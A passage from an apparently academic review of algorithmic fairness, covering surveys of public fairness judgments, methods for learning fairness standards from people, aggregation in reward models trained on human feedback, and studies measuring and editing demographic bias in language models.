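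Larger surveys confirm that people treat equality as one consideration among several. Bansak and Paulson had people choose between decision-makers that differed in their false positive rates for white and minority defendants and in how many released defendants committed crimes. They asked similar questions about loans. The gap between the two false positive rates affected people's choices, but they did not give it high priority. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, found that support for algorithms with more equal effects fell sharply as the algorithms became less accurate. People cared more about equal effects when the alternative produced large gaps. None of the usual fairness criteria describes someone who wants equality but will accept some inequality to avoid giving up too much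 of something else. An objective that penalizes inequality and weighs that penalty against other goals comes closer.

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, argue that people accept unequal accuracy when they think it has a legitimate cause. Their 85 participants, most of whom knew something about machine learning, rated cancer-prediction models for two unnamed races. In one question, a model trained only on race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three combined models: one 88% accurate for both races, one 83% accurate for both, and one 88% accurate for A and 78% for B. When the separate models differed like this, people gave the unequal combined model the highest average rating. When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants knew nothing about them, they preferred equal accuracy.

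The high rating for the unequal model is odd, because that model missed more cancers in race B than the first option did and was no better for race A. Perhaps participants doubted that the first option was possible, or rated how well each option matched the figures they had just read. Tong and colleagues suggest that the original figures acted as an anchor. The unequal model's lead over the first option was also statistically weak. Participants did pay attention to the cause of the gap. They favoured the unequal model more clearly when the group with *less* training data had the higher accuracy, since a shortage of data could not explain the other group's worse results.

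### Do affected groups judge differently?

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 Americans about algorithms for hiring and bail decisions. Some participants read that the algorithm treated people with similar records alike regardless of group, while others read that it favoured historically marginalised groups or historically privileged ones. Participants of every race and political leaning approved of equal treatment, and they generally condemned favouring privileged groups.

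Participants disagreed about tools that favour marginalised groups. For hiring, the more liberal people were, the more they trusted and supported such a tool, while race made no significant difference. For bail, participants who were not white considered the tool fairer and supported it more than white participants did, while politics made no significant difference. Mourali and colleagues found a similar political divide, in which Democrats put equal effects ahead of accuracy and Republicans put accuracy first.

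ProPublica and Northpointe could both accept the principle of equal treatment, so agreeing on it does not settle the COMPAS dispute. Part of the disagreement over marginalised groups was about which groups count as marginalised. When Lima and colleagues asked this in the bail study, white participants were less likely to name racial minorities. Telling people beforehand that courts or employers had long discriminated did not change their views of any tool. Either they did not believe this or they did not think it justified different treatment.

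Other studies found smaller differences or none. In the crime study by Srivastava and colleagues, demographic parity fitted the judgments of 82% of white participants and 72% of other participants, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. Cheng and colleagues saw no division between social workers and parents, but their study had only 12 participants, too few to rule one out. The race of the person being judged can also matter. In the second experiment by Saxena and colleagues, when two loan applicants had very different repayment rates, participants considered it fairer to give all the money to the better borrower than to split it equally, but only if the better borrower was Black.

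None of the bail studies specifically recruited defendants, and Cheng and colleagues recruited parents through parent groups and social media rather than through the child-welfare system. A participant's race is a poor proxy for having waited in jail or been visited by an investigator. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about whether people with those experiences judge fairness differently.

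### How far to trust the answers

Many participants did not understand the criteria. Sasaki and colleagues analysed answers only from the 1,533 of 4,000 participants who got at least four of eight comprehension questions right. In France, only 241 of 1,000 did. Excluding the others makes the remaining answers more meaningful but less representative of the public. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that quotas may have made the French favour equal numbers, but they also mention that this criterion was the easiest to understand and came first on the list. Equalised odds includes equal opportunity, so the difference between the Chinese sample and the other Asian and American samples may partly reflect confusion between similar options.

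Small changes in a question can change the answer. Harrison and colleagues asked separately whether each of 24 versions of their models was biased and whether it was fair. Participants leaned towards calling 16 of them unbiased but only one of them fair. So when participants in the study by Srivastava and colleagues picked the more "discriminatory" algorithm, they may not have been judging which one was less fair. van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, showed 80 people the same kind of results in different charts, and the choice of chart changed how fair the results seemed. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2025), in *Utility on the brain*, asked how an employment agency should allocate job coaching. People who were first guided to think about the benefits and harms to those affected chose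 different criteria from people who were not. This difference alone does not show whether the guidance improved their judgments or steered them.

The samples were biased. In the study by Srivastava and colleagues, 74% of participants were liberal, compared with 33% of Americans. Tong and colleagues recruited mainly through university mailing lists and data science groups, and kept 85 of the 380 people who started. Participants also had nothing at stake in their answers. Saxena and colleagues point to research on self-driving cars in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but did not want to buy one. Someone who accepts a 45% false positive rate for strangers might likewise object to it if they were the defendant.

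### Can popular judgment set the standard?

Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate criterion for a setting is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness there, because algorithms affect people's lives. Hosseini (2023), in *The Fairness Fair*, similarly argues that human judgment should determine what counts as a fair solution, and that a designer's approval is not enough. Consulting the people affected is also practical, because they may know about effects that designers miss. Cheng and colleagues describe a Boston plan to change school starting times, which was meant to cut bus costs and improve racial equity. Its designers overlooked the burden on families with children at several schools, especially poorer parents who could not change their working hours, and the plan failed for lack of support.

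A widely shared view can be unjust, and a survey would record a county's prejudices as accurately as its better judgments. Srivastava and colleagues call their approach descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about morality, and describing beliefs does not show that they are right. Popular views can also conflict, as when participants endorsed both equal error rates and equal flagging rates, and any rule for combining such answers has to override some of them.

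Officials who reject the majority's view must still justify their own. On Gabriel's account, a court that adopts equal false positive rates against public opinion must give the people affected a reason they could accept. The fact that experts chose the criterion is not such a reason. Tong and colleagues warn that overriding differences people consider justified may destroy trust in a tool, but that deferring to people who overlook structural inequality may reinforce that inequality.

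A justification that most respondents like may not be one that the people affected could accept. Lima and colleagues found that participants, on average, rated a bail tool that favoured marginalised groups as badly as one that favoured privileged groups. But 67% of the participants were white, and the average depends on how many people of each race took part. Counting votes would let the larger group decide a question on which the smaller one may have more at stake, and would give mistaken beliefs about who faces discrimination the same weight as accurate ones. The reasons people give are often more useful than the totals, because others can check them. If a parent objects that a plan ignores families with children at two schools, the objection can be verified however few parents raise it. An algorithm that learns only from people's choices would miss those reasons.

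## Experiments in learning a fairness standard from people

Value learning means inferring an objective from people's choices, judgements or feedback instead of writing it down. If a court learned a fairness standard this way, it might not have to choose between calibration and equal error rates. The court would ask people about particular cases, and a program would work out the standard behind their answers.

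### The missing distance

Individual fairness needs this kind of help because its definition leaves something for people to fill in. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, a decision rule M gives each person a probability of each outcome. The rule is fair if, for every two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d(x, y) is how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is how differently the rule treats them. When the only outcomes are jail and release, D is the difference between their chances of jail. If two defendants are 0.1 apart and one has a 30% chance of jail, the other's chance must be between 20% and 40%.

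A rule that gives everyone the same chance always meets the condition, so Dwork and colleagues use a program to search, among the rules that meet it, for the one that best serves the decision-maker's goals. They prove that the condition guarantees similar selection rates for two groups only if d places the groups close together overall. If Maria measures distance by recorded arrests, the two groups of defendants in her county are far apart, and her tool could flag one group much more often. If Ruth discounts arrests that she blames on unjust poverty, the groups move closer together, and the same condition requires more similar flagging rates. Maria and Ruth could therefore both endorse individual fairness and still disagree as much as before.

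Dwork and colleagues say that the similarity measure d should ideally capture the truth about who is similar, and otherwise society's best approximation to it, though their mathematics works equally well with a bad measure. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it.

### Asking who resembles whom

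Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes learning d from a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field well enough to recognise similar cases but does not have to explain how. Few people could say that two defendants are 0.37 apart, so the method relies mostly on the easier question of whether one defendant is more like a second or a third.

The program picks one person as a reference point and uses the easy questions to sort everyone else by distance from that person. It then asks for numerical distances at a few places in the ordering and estimates the rest. For 1,000 people, the sorting takes about 10,000 easy questions, whereas asking about every pair would take 499,500 numerical judgements.

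Suppose Ann is 0.2 from the reference person and Ben is 0.5. Ann and Ben must then be at least 0.3 apart, because otherwise the route from the reference person to Ben through Ann would be shorter than the direct one. The program therefore lets their treatment differ by up to 0.3. The true distance could be as much as 0.7, but an underestimate only makes the rule stricter than necessary. However, if Ann and Ben were both 0.5 from the reference person, the program would have to treat them alike even if they had little else in common. Adding more reference people reduces this problem.

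Ilvento's proofs assume a single arbiter or several who always agree. Ilvento does not expect real arbiters to agree, and would worry about any system in which they never disagreed. Suppose one arbiter puts two defendants 0.1 apart and another puts them 0.4 apart. Their chances of jail can differ by up to 10 percentage points if the program uses the smaller number, and by up to 40 if it uses the larger. Ilvento recommends discussing serious disagreements, and perhaps using a fair procedure instead of a learned measure where society has no shared view of who is similar. Ilvento leaves the choice of arbiters to philosophy, policy and society at large.

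Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, dropped the distance measure and tested their method on 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants from ProPublica's data and said whether a fair tool should treat the two alike. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race and criminal record, but not whether the person reoffended. For each student, a program then looked for the most accurate model whose predictions differed by no more than a set tolerance within every pair the student said should be treated alike.

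With no constraints, the best model was wrong 32% of the time. The program could largely satisfy some students' judgements with only a small loss of accuracy. For others, the program could do no better than mix its best model with random guesses, and the error rose as high as 50%. The number of pairs a student marked explained only part of this difference between students. Among those who marked about 16 pairs, error rates at one intermediate tolerance varied by nearly eight percentage points.

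The students produced 1,432 constraints. Meeting all of them exactly would have left the model no better than guessing. But when the program could select which constraints to break, its error returned to 32%, and it violated the constraints by only about 25% on average. Jung and colleagues infer that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty.

That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the program discards the judgements that would reduce accuracy most, and it measures accuracy by arrests. A student who thinks the police over-arrest Black people might mark two defendants with very different records as alike, and the program is most likely to discard judgements of that kind. The method also weights each constraint by the share of the panel that endorses it. If 90% of a panel endorse one constraint and 10% endorse another, breaking the first uses up nine times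 as much of the program's allowance for violations as breaking the second by the same amount.

Jung and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The students had no stake in the tool, and the researchers suggest asking prison inmates instead.

### What the panel sees

In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) asks separately which defendants are similar and how far apart their scores may be, two questions that Jung and colleagues asked together. For the second question, 30 Black and 30 white Americans gave 12,000 judgements about gaps between the scores of similar defendants. The median tolerated gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.039 among Black respondents and 0.063 among white respondents. Chance could explain the difference, and people within each group disagreed too.

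Each panel judged defendants of its own race, so the answers set no limit on how much scores could differ between the races. Shah points out that a tool could give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in the other a score of 1 and still satisfy both panels' rules. Preventing this requires comparisons across communities, and Shah describes adding them as a further normative choice.

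Shah also shows how a tool can satisfy the panels without giving them what they presumably wanted. Training a model with the panels' tolerances cut its violations from 22% of the pairs tested to 3% and lowered its accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%. Moving every score nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5 removed the violations and left accuracy unchanged. A defendant's score of 0.9 would become 0.54 and another's score of 0.2 would become 0.47, so a court with a cut-off of 0.5 would still detain the first and release the second. The scores would also be nearly useless as probabilities, so a defender of calibration would object to them.

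Meeting several people's standards at once can require much larger changes than meeting any one of them. In Shah's example, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One standard lets the first two scores differ by at most 1/6, and likewise the last two. Another sets the same limit for the middle two. Either standard alone requires moving scores by 1/12. Together they require the first and last scores to be within 1/2 of each other, which means moving each by 1/4.

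What a program can learn also depends on the information participants see. Jung and colleagues showed the defendants' race, but Shah left it out, so the judgements Shah collected cannot show whether people think race should matter. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) tests the effect of this choice by showing people the same 14 pairs of real defendants with different sets of facts. The study also pays bonuses to encourage judgements that accord with "common sense". The bonuses may discourage careless answers, but they could also discourage sincere dissent, which a method for learning people's values ought to record.

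### Asking which model is better

Instead of comparing defendants, people can compare whole models. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, assume that a person judges a model by a cost with unknown weights. For a yes-or-no decision about two groups, it is

(1 − λ)(a₁ × false positive rate + a₂ × false negative rate) + λ(b₁ × gap in false positive rates + b₂ × gap in false negative rates).

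The weights a₁ and a₂ represent how bad each kind of error is, b₁ and b₂ represent how bad each gap between the groups is, and λ represents how much the gaps matter compared with the errors.

The program finds the weights in three stages. It first describes pairs of imaginary models that treat both groups identically. The gaps are zero, so the person's choices depend only on a₁ and a₂. Next, it describes models that flag everyone in one group but have varying error rates for the other. This fixes which group has the higher rate of each error, so the program can separate the gap weights from the error weights. Finally, it tries different values of λ, narrowing the range with each answer.

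The two-group example used to explain the impossibility theorems shows what λ does. Across both groups, the calibrated tool had a false positive rate of 12% and a false negative rate of 32%, and these rates differed between the groups by 14 and 30 points. The lottery raised the overall rates to 13.5% and 46% but eliminated both gaps. Someone who weights the two error rates equally, and the two gaps equally, should prefer the lottery if λ is above about 0.26. A court that learned its citizens' λ would therefore know which of the two they prefer.

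In tests with simulated users, the method recovered the weights closely. It also ranked real models almost exactly as those users would have, and did better than common defaults such as accuracy. But by the paper's formula, reaching the precision used in the tests takes roughly 550 questions for two groups and about 3,600 for five, which could tire real people. The survey by Srivastava and colleagues needed only about 20 because it had to pick one of four known criteria. The guarantees also assume that people answer wrongly only when two models are nearly equal by the standard being learned, although in surveys, changing only the chart has altered people's judgements.

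There is little evidence from real users. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) describes a preliminary trial in which ten people compared tables of correct and incorrect predictions. The trial recovered the weights they placed on errors but did not cover gaps between groups. For *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022), Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues built a web interface and ran a user study. They note that the existing approach assumes people find it easiest to compare models through statistics like the ones in those tables.

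The program can learn only the weights in a formula that someone else wrote, however well people answer. Hiranandani and colleagues' formula covers error rates and the gaps between them. A person who cares about predictive parity, or who objects to jailing anyone on a forecast, cannot express that by choosing between models.

### Models that vote

WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, gives people more control over the standard and combines their views openly. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that serve people in need. Sending a donation to the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time, but a more distant one may serve poorer people.

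Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's staff helped to design the rule. Participants could write a scoring rule themselves or answer questions about pairs of possible recipients, from which a program learned a model of their priorities. They then chose the version that represented them better. When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. A *Borda count* combines the rankings by giving each recipient one point for every recipient ranked below it on each list. Staff see the top recommendations and make the final choice.

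Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. Lee and colleagues report that the algorithm distributed food more equitably than staff had, without reducing efficiency, and that building it exposed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. Participants also helped decide how many votes each type of stakeholder should get, and they gave the staff the largest share.

This is the most encouraging of the experiments, because the participants were affected by the decisions and could see how their votes counted. It was also a favourable case, since the participants shared a goal, nobody faced jail, and an organisation that missed one donation could receive the next. The families who ate the food took part only through the organisations that served them. A county that tried the same approach to bail would have to decide how many votes to give defendants, victims and the police,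 and those groups would be less likely to agree on the answer.

### One reward for people who disagree

Chatbot developers also use people's comparisons. Annotators choose between two answers, and the developers train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually train a single reward model on everyone's choices rather than a separate one for each person.

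Suppose a county trains an assistant this way to recommend bail policies, and 60 of its 100 annotators prefer policy A to policy B. The usual reward model assumes that

share preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two policies. A share of 60% gives r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An assistant trained to get the highest reward will recommend A every time, and the other 40 annotators might as well have stayed at home. The difference would also be 0.41 if all 100 annotators were torn between the policies and each chose A six times out of ten. The reward model cannot distinguish a divided public from an indecisive one.

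Developers usually penalise a system for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which softens the effect but may not help the minority much. If the assistant originally recommended each policy half the time and the penalty had a weight of 0.1, it would still recommend A 98% of the time after training.

Adding a third policy can reverse the result:

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
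|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | C |
| 40 | B | C | A |

A still beats both B and C by 60 to 40. But if annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the reward model ranks B first. Fitting sets the rewards so that each policy's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, which is 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. A policy with a higher average win rate must get a higher reward. A Borda count gives the same order, with 120 points for A, 140 for B and 40 for C. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that standard training on human feedback implicitly combines the preferences of people who disagree by Borda count.

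B may well be the best compromise, since it is nobody's last choice. But the county never decided to use a Borda count, and the rule has side effects that the county might want to avoid. B wins only because C is among the options, even though C is nobody's first choice, so whoever selects the policies for comparison can change the result. Annotators can also change it by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, the points would be 120 for A, 80 for B and 100 for C, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport in this way. They also propose predicting a range of possible scores for each answer, which can reveal disagreement that a single score hides.

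In 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues tested such methods against axioms from voting theory. One axiom requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking should too. They proved that standard reward models can violate it when the reward depends on a limited set of features, because a model that fits the other comparisons better may get the unanimous one wrong. They also designed rules that satisfy more of the axioms, so the failure is avoidable. But someone has to decide which axioms matter. For instance, many people would accept B in the example even though a majority prefers A.

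### Protecting the minority

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a different rule in 2024, after proving that a single reward model cannot represent sufficiently diverse preferences. Their method groups annotators with similar preferences, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the system to maximize the lowest reward among the groups. In their experiments with language models, this raised minority groups' win rates by more than 33% without making the majority worse off.

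Comparisons alone are not enough to apply this *maximin* rule. Suppose policies A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for the majority, and 0, 2 and 1 for the minority. B is best by the maximin rule because its lowest reward is 1, while A and C each have a lowest reward of 0. If we add 2 to all the minority's rewards, the differences between those rewards stay the same, so the new numbers predict the same choices. But A is now the best policy, with a lowest reward of 2. Comparisons cannot determine which set of numbers is right, because they show how each group ranks the policies but not which group is worse off. Someone has to put the groups on a common scale, and for bail that means judging how bad a week in jail is compared with being the victim of a crime.

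Maximin also gives great influence to a small group with extreme views. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use a more flexible rule, a generalised Gini welfare function. It ranks the groups' benefits from lowest to highest and adds them up, giving less weight to each successive benefit. Suppose one policy gives two groups benefits of 10 and 2, and another gives them 6 and 5. The first has the higher total, but if the weights sum to 1, the second scores higher whenever the weight on the worse-off group is above 4/7. Nearly equal weights come close to maximising the total, and putting almost all the weight on the worst-off group comes close to maximin.

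In 2023, Siddique and two co-authors combined this rule with learning from human comparisons. The 2026 method instead adjusts a finished system's choices while it is in use, without retraining it. In the experiments, it made benefits fairer across groups while largely preserving performance on the original task. It works only if the designers can observe each group's benefits separately, and they must supply the weights w. An official could change w to protect the worst-off group more, but the method provides no way to decide by how much.

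### Where the choice goes

These methods reduce what designers have to decide alone. A designer may not know how much accuracy people would give up for a smaller gap in error rates, and a well-run panel can supply an estimate. But with each method, someone still has to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine their answers. Großmann cites a 2025 argument by Baum and Slavkovik that combining people's preferences may merely relocate such choices. For example, if the county recruited another 30 annotators who shared the minority's view, B would beat A by 70 to 60, even though nobody had changed their mind.

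Jung and colleagues' method lets people say that two defendants deserve equal treatment, but not that both should go free. A tool that jailed everyone would meet every such constraint. Jung and colleagues chose this limit deliberately because they distinguish fairness from justice. They recall the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said after a campus protest that the police had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, since they were hitting everyone else as well. Someone who holds the institutional thesis would say that the method cannot record the complaint a court most needs to hear, which is that people are being treated unjustly even if they are treated equally.

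Großmann cites recent work arguing that preferences capture only part of what people value, and that a system should learn how people weigh the reasons for a decision as well as which option they pick. Such a system might learn why a parent objects to a school timetable, which a vote alone would not reveal.

A supporter of value learning can reply that somebody has to make these choices anyway, and that it is better to make them openly and be ready to revise them. This is a good reply, because defendants could challenge a published panel, its questions and its voting rule, whereas nobody can challenge a weight on the harm of detention that a court has never stated. Revision can also be easy. Ilvento suggests keeping a separate measure of similarity for each arbiter, so that officials can add or remove arbiters without discarding the rest of the work.

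The reply supports WeBuildAI more than an ordinary reward model, whose developers may not know that they are using a Borda count. It also depends on who can demand a revision. LaCroix calls for affected communities to have the power to challenge decisions, and a panel chosen and paid by the county does not give them that power. Even with regular consultation, a system can change the values by which people later judge it, a problem Großmann calls "performative target shift." After ten years of risk scores, a new panel might accept gaps between defendants that the first panel would have rejected, perhaps because its members had learned something or had grown used to the scores.

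## Measured bias and written fairness rules in language models

A bail tool makes one kind of prediction about one kind of person. A large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may screen job applicants in one conversation and write a bedtime story in the next. A bedtime story has no false positive rate because it contains no predictions to check.

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that the standard fairness criteria do not carry over to a model with many uses. Group criteria such as equalised odds compare predictions with outcomes in a known population, such as the defendants in one county. A language model is trained on text that represents no identifiable population, and people everywhere use it. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that, trivial cases aside, no model can perform fairly on every population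 it might be applied to. Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar two people are, and a measure designed for bail would make little sense for medical advice. Counterfactual fairness requires that a model would have given a person the same output if that person had belonged to a different group. To check this, researchers need to know how group membership affects everything else about the person, which is hard to establish for one task and harder for many.

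Developers cannot avoid the problem by hiding people's race or gender from the model, because text is full of other clues. Language models can easily guess personal characteristics from someone's Reddit posts. Removing the clues can also remove meaning from the text. Anthis and colleagues imagine a story in which Alice, who grew up in Portugal, finds a trip to South America easy. If the story didn't mention Portugal, readers would lose the hint that she went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese.

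Combining fair models can also produce an unfair system. Suppose an employer requires applicants to pass two screening models, each of which accepts half of the men and half of the women. If both models accept the same men but have no accepted women in common, half of the men and none of the women pass both.

The paper's title overstates its argument. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically, and many of the difficulties shrink when a company uses a model for one task. An employer hiring for a particular job has a population of applicants, a decision to make and, eventually, a record of who did well. The argument is stronger against the idea that a developer could certify a model as fair once, for every use. Großmann cites a similar result, a 2026 proof by Agarwal that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify that a system is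 aligned when its possible inputs are unlimited. Anthis and colleagues recommend testing models in specific contexts and involving the people affected in designing the tests.

### Changing only the name

Many of these tests borrow a method from social science. In an American experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications and received 50% more callbacks for names like Emily and Greg than for names like Lakisha and Jamal. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way by submitting the same text twice and changing only the name or the stated group.

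The method needs no outcome label because it compares the model's answers only with each other. In terms of individual fairness, it sets the distance between two otherwise identical applicants at zero, so any difference in treatment is a violation. It is a weaker test than counterfactual fairness, since a person who had grown up in another group would probably have a different history as well as a different name.

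Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, applied the method to 70 hypothetical decisions in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). The decisions ranged from granting a visa or a mortgage to going on a date, and "yes" was always the better outcome for the person concerned. They varied the person's age, gender and race in each decision, using nine ages, three genders and five races, and recorded the probability that Claude 2.0 would answer "yes" to each of the 9,450 resulting prompts.

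Their discrimination score compares a group with a baseline of 60-year-old white men. If the probability of "yes" is p for the group and q for the baseline, the score is

ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)).

A score of 0 means equal treatment. A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%, or a 90% chance to 96%.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial effects were smaller when the prompt gave only a name, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Rewriting the prompts in an emotional style made the effects larger, and a formal list of facts made them smaller, but neither changed their direction.

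Simple instructions removed most of the difference. When Tamkin and colleagues told the model that discrimination was illegal, or asked it to ignore demographic details, the average score fell to about 0.15, enough to raise a 50% chance to 54%. The new decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones. The correlation matters because a model that gave everyone the same answer would score 0.

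Tamkin and colleagues could only speculate about the cause. The people who rated answers during training may have had different preferences from the typical American voter, or the model may have learned a broader lesson than the raters intended from examples meant to counteract racism and sexism. The study does not settle whether favouring disadvantaged groups is wrong. They cite the long debate over affirmative action and describe their instructions as a dial that companies and governments can set for themselves.

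### Fairness to the person asking

People use chatbots to write their own CVs more often than to judge other people's. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) therefore studied whether OpenAI's models replied differently to users with different names. ChatGPT can store a user's name between conversations. The researchers drew on 1.1 million real prompts covering 66 common tasks and tested six models. GPT-4o, one of the six, compared pairs of replies and judged whether the difference between them reinforced a harmful stereotype.

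Replies also vary by chance, so a single pair of replies is weak evidence of bias. One prompt asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of educational and engineering projects depended on the user's name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers replaced "5" with "some". To allow for chance, they subtracted how often reverse stereotypes appeared, such as engineering for a woman and education for a man, from how often ordinary ones did.

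On a random sample of English prompts, every model had a net rate of harmful gender stereotypes below 0.1%. Open-ended tasks had the highest rates. For requests to write a story, the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2%, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. There was no significant difference by gender or race in the quality of replies. Rates of harmful stereotypes were about twice as high when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from the user's written instructions.

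The study also supports the idea that training can bring a model closer to a value. Across four models and tasks, the final stages of training, which include learning from feedback, reduced the stereotypes GPT-4o measured by a factor of about 3 to 12. GPT-4o's ratings correlated closely with people's for gender (0.86) but much less for comparisons of Hispanic and white names (0.34), so the racial results are less reliable.

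Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 harmful differences in every 100 million pairs of replies, and individual users would be unlikely to notice them. The method can also miss some kinds of unfairness because it keeps the user's message the same, while real groups of users write in different styles and about different subjects. If a chatbot gave worse answers to people who wrote in a particular dialect, changing their names would not reveal it.

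### Hiring prompts with realistic details

Short, artificial prompts can make a model look fairer than it is. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real IT CVs under names that suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a reminder of the law to detailed principles for fair hiring. With simple prompts, these instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

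Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, three leading commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) selected Black applicants for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same CVs. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The gap for Mistral Small, a smaller model, grew from 2 points with simple prompts to 11 points with Meta's details.

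The gaps in the study reached 12 points and, wherever they appeared, favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Bertrand and Mullainathan found the opposite among human employers, so an auditor who expected the models to copy that bias would test for it in the wrong direction. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description was responsible, but the gaps remained when they removed it.

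A 12-point gap in interview rates can pass or fail the 80% rule used in hiring audits, depending on how selective the employer is. Interview rates of 50% and 38% give a ratio of 0.76, which fails, but rates of 90% and 78% give 0.87, which passes. An extremely selective model can have no gap. When told to accept only the top 10%, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone, so Karvonen and Marks had to use an older version of Claude for that part of the test.

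The gaps are failures of intent alignment, because nobody had asked the models to prefer groups that have suffered discrimination and the prompts told them not to. This is true whichever view of affirmative action is correct. Some people may welcome such a preference, and Ruth, who thought defendants should not be penalized for unjust poverty, might support one in hiring. The gaps also fit the part of the misspecification thesis about systems that learn something other than what their designers specified.

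A model that treated identical CVs identically would pass a name test but could still fail calibration, as the employer in Lippert-Rasmussen's job market did. Karvonen and Marks did not measure who would have done the job well, so their results cannot show whether the models' choices were calibrated or had equal error rates.

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and employers can now use much newer ones. The size and direction of the gaps may have changed.

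### Editing a model instead of instructing it

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove race and gender from the model's internal calculations. Their method resembles an older technique for *word embeddings*, in which software represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to words that people use in similar ways. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the numbers for "she" from those for "he" to find a direction that represented gender. "Computer programmer" lay towards the male end and "homemaker" towards the female end. If w is a word's list of numbers and g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected word is

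w′ = w − (w · g)g.

The term w · g measures how far the word lies along the gender direction, and subtracting (w · g)g sets that distance to zero. Großmann's example of "receptionist" and "queen" uses this method. The formula would work equally well on both words, so the choice to correct only "receptionist" comes from the list of words, which the formula does not show.

The correction may also remove less bias than it appears to. In 2019 Gonen and Goldberg found that words with similar stereotypes tended to stay close together afterwards, and concluded that such methods were "mostly hiding the bias". For example, "receptionist" could have no measurable gender and still be close to other words that people associate with women.

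A language model produces similar lists of numbers, called activations, at each stage of processing a text. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for prompts about Black and white people to find a direction for race, and did the same for gender. Setting the distance along these directions to zero badly damaged one family of models, so they moved it to the midpoint between the two groups instead. For an activation v, a direction u and a midpoint b, the correction is

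v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

If one group averages 3 and the other averages 1, the correction moves every activation to the midpoint, 2, along that direction.

This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It worked even when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership of a college alumni network (Howard or Morehouse for Black applicants, Georgetown or Emory for white ones). The researchers had found the race direction using a separate set of artificial prompts, so this suggests that the models represent race similarly wherever the information comes from. Gonen and Goldberg's objection has less force here because Karvonen and Marks measured the models' decisions as well as correcting their internal numbers.

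The edit modestly lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Three of the four models lost about one percentage point or less, and the fourth lost 3.7. Karvonen and Marks could test the edit only on models whose internal workings are open to outsiders, so they could not try it on the commercial models that showed the same bias. They also corrected for only two races and two genders. An employer who wanted to correct the age bias that Tamkin and colleagues found would first have to decide that age should not matter, and then find another direction to edit.

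### When treating groups alike is a mistake

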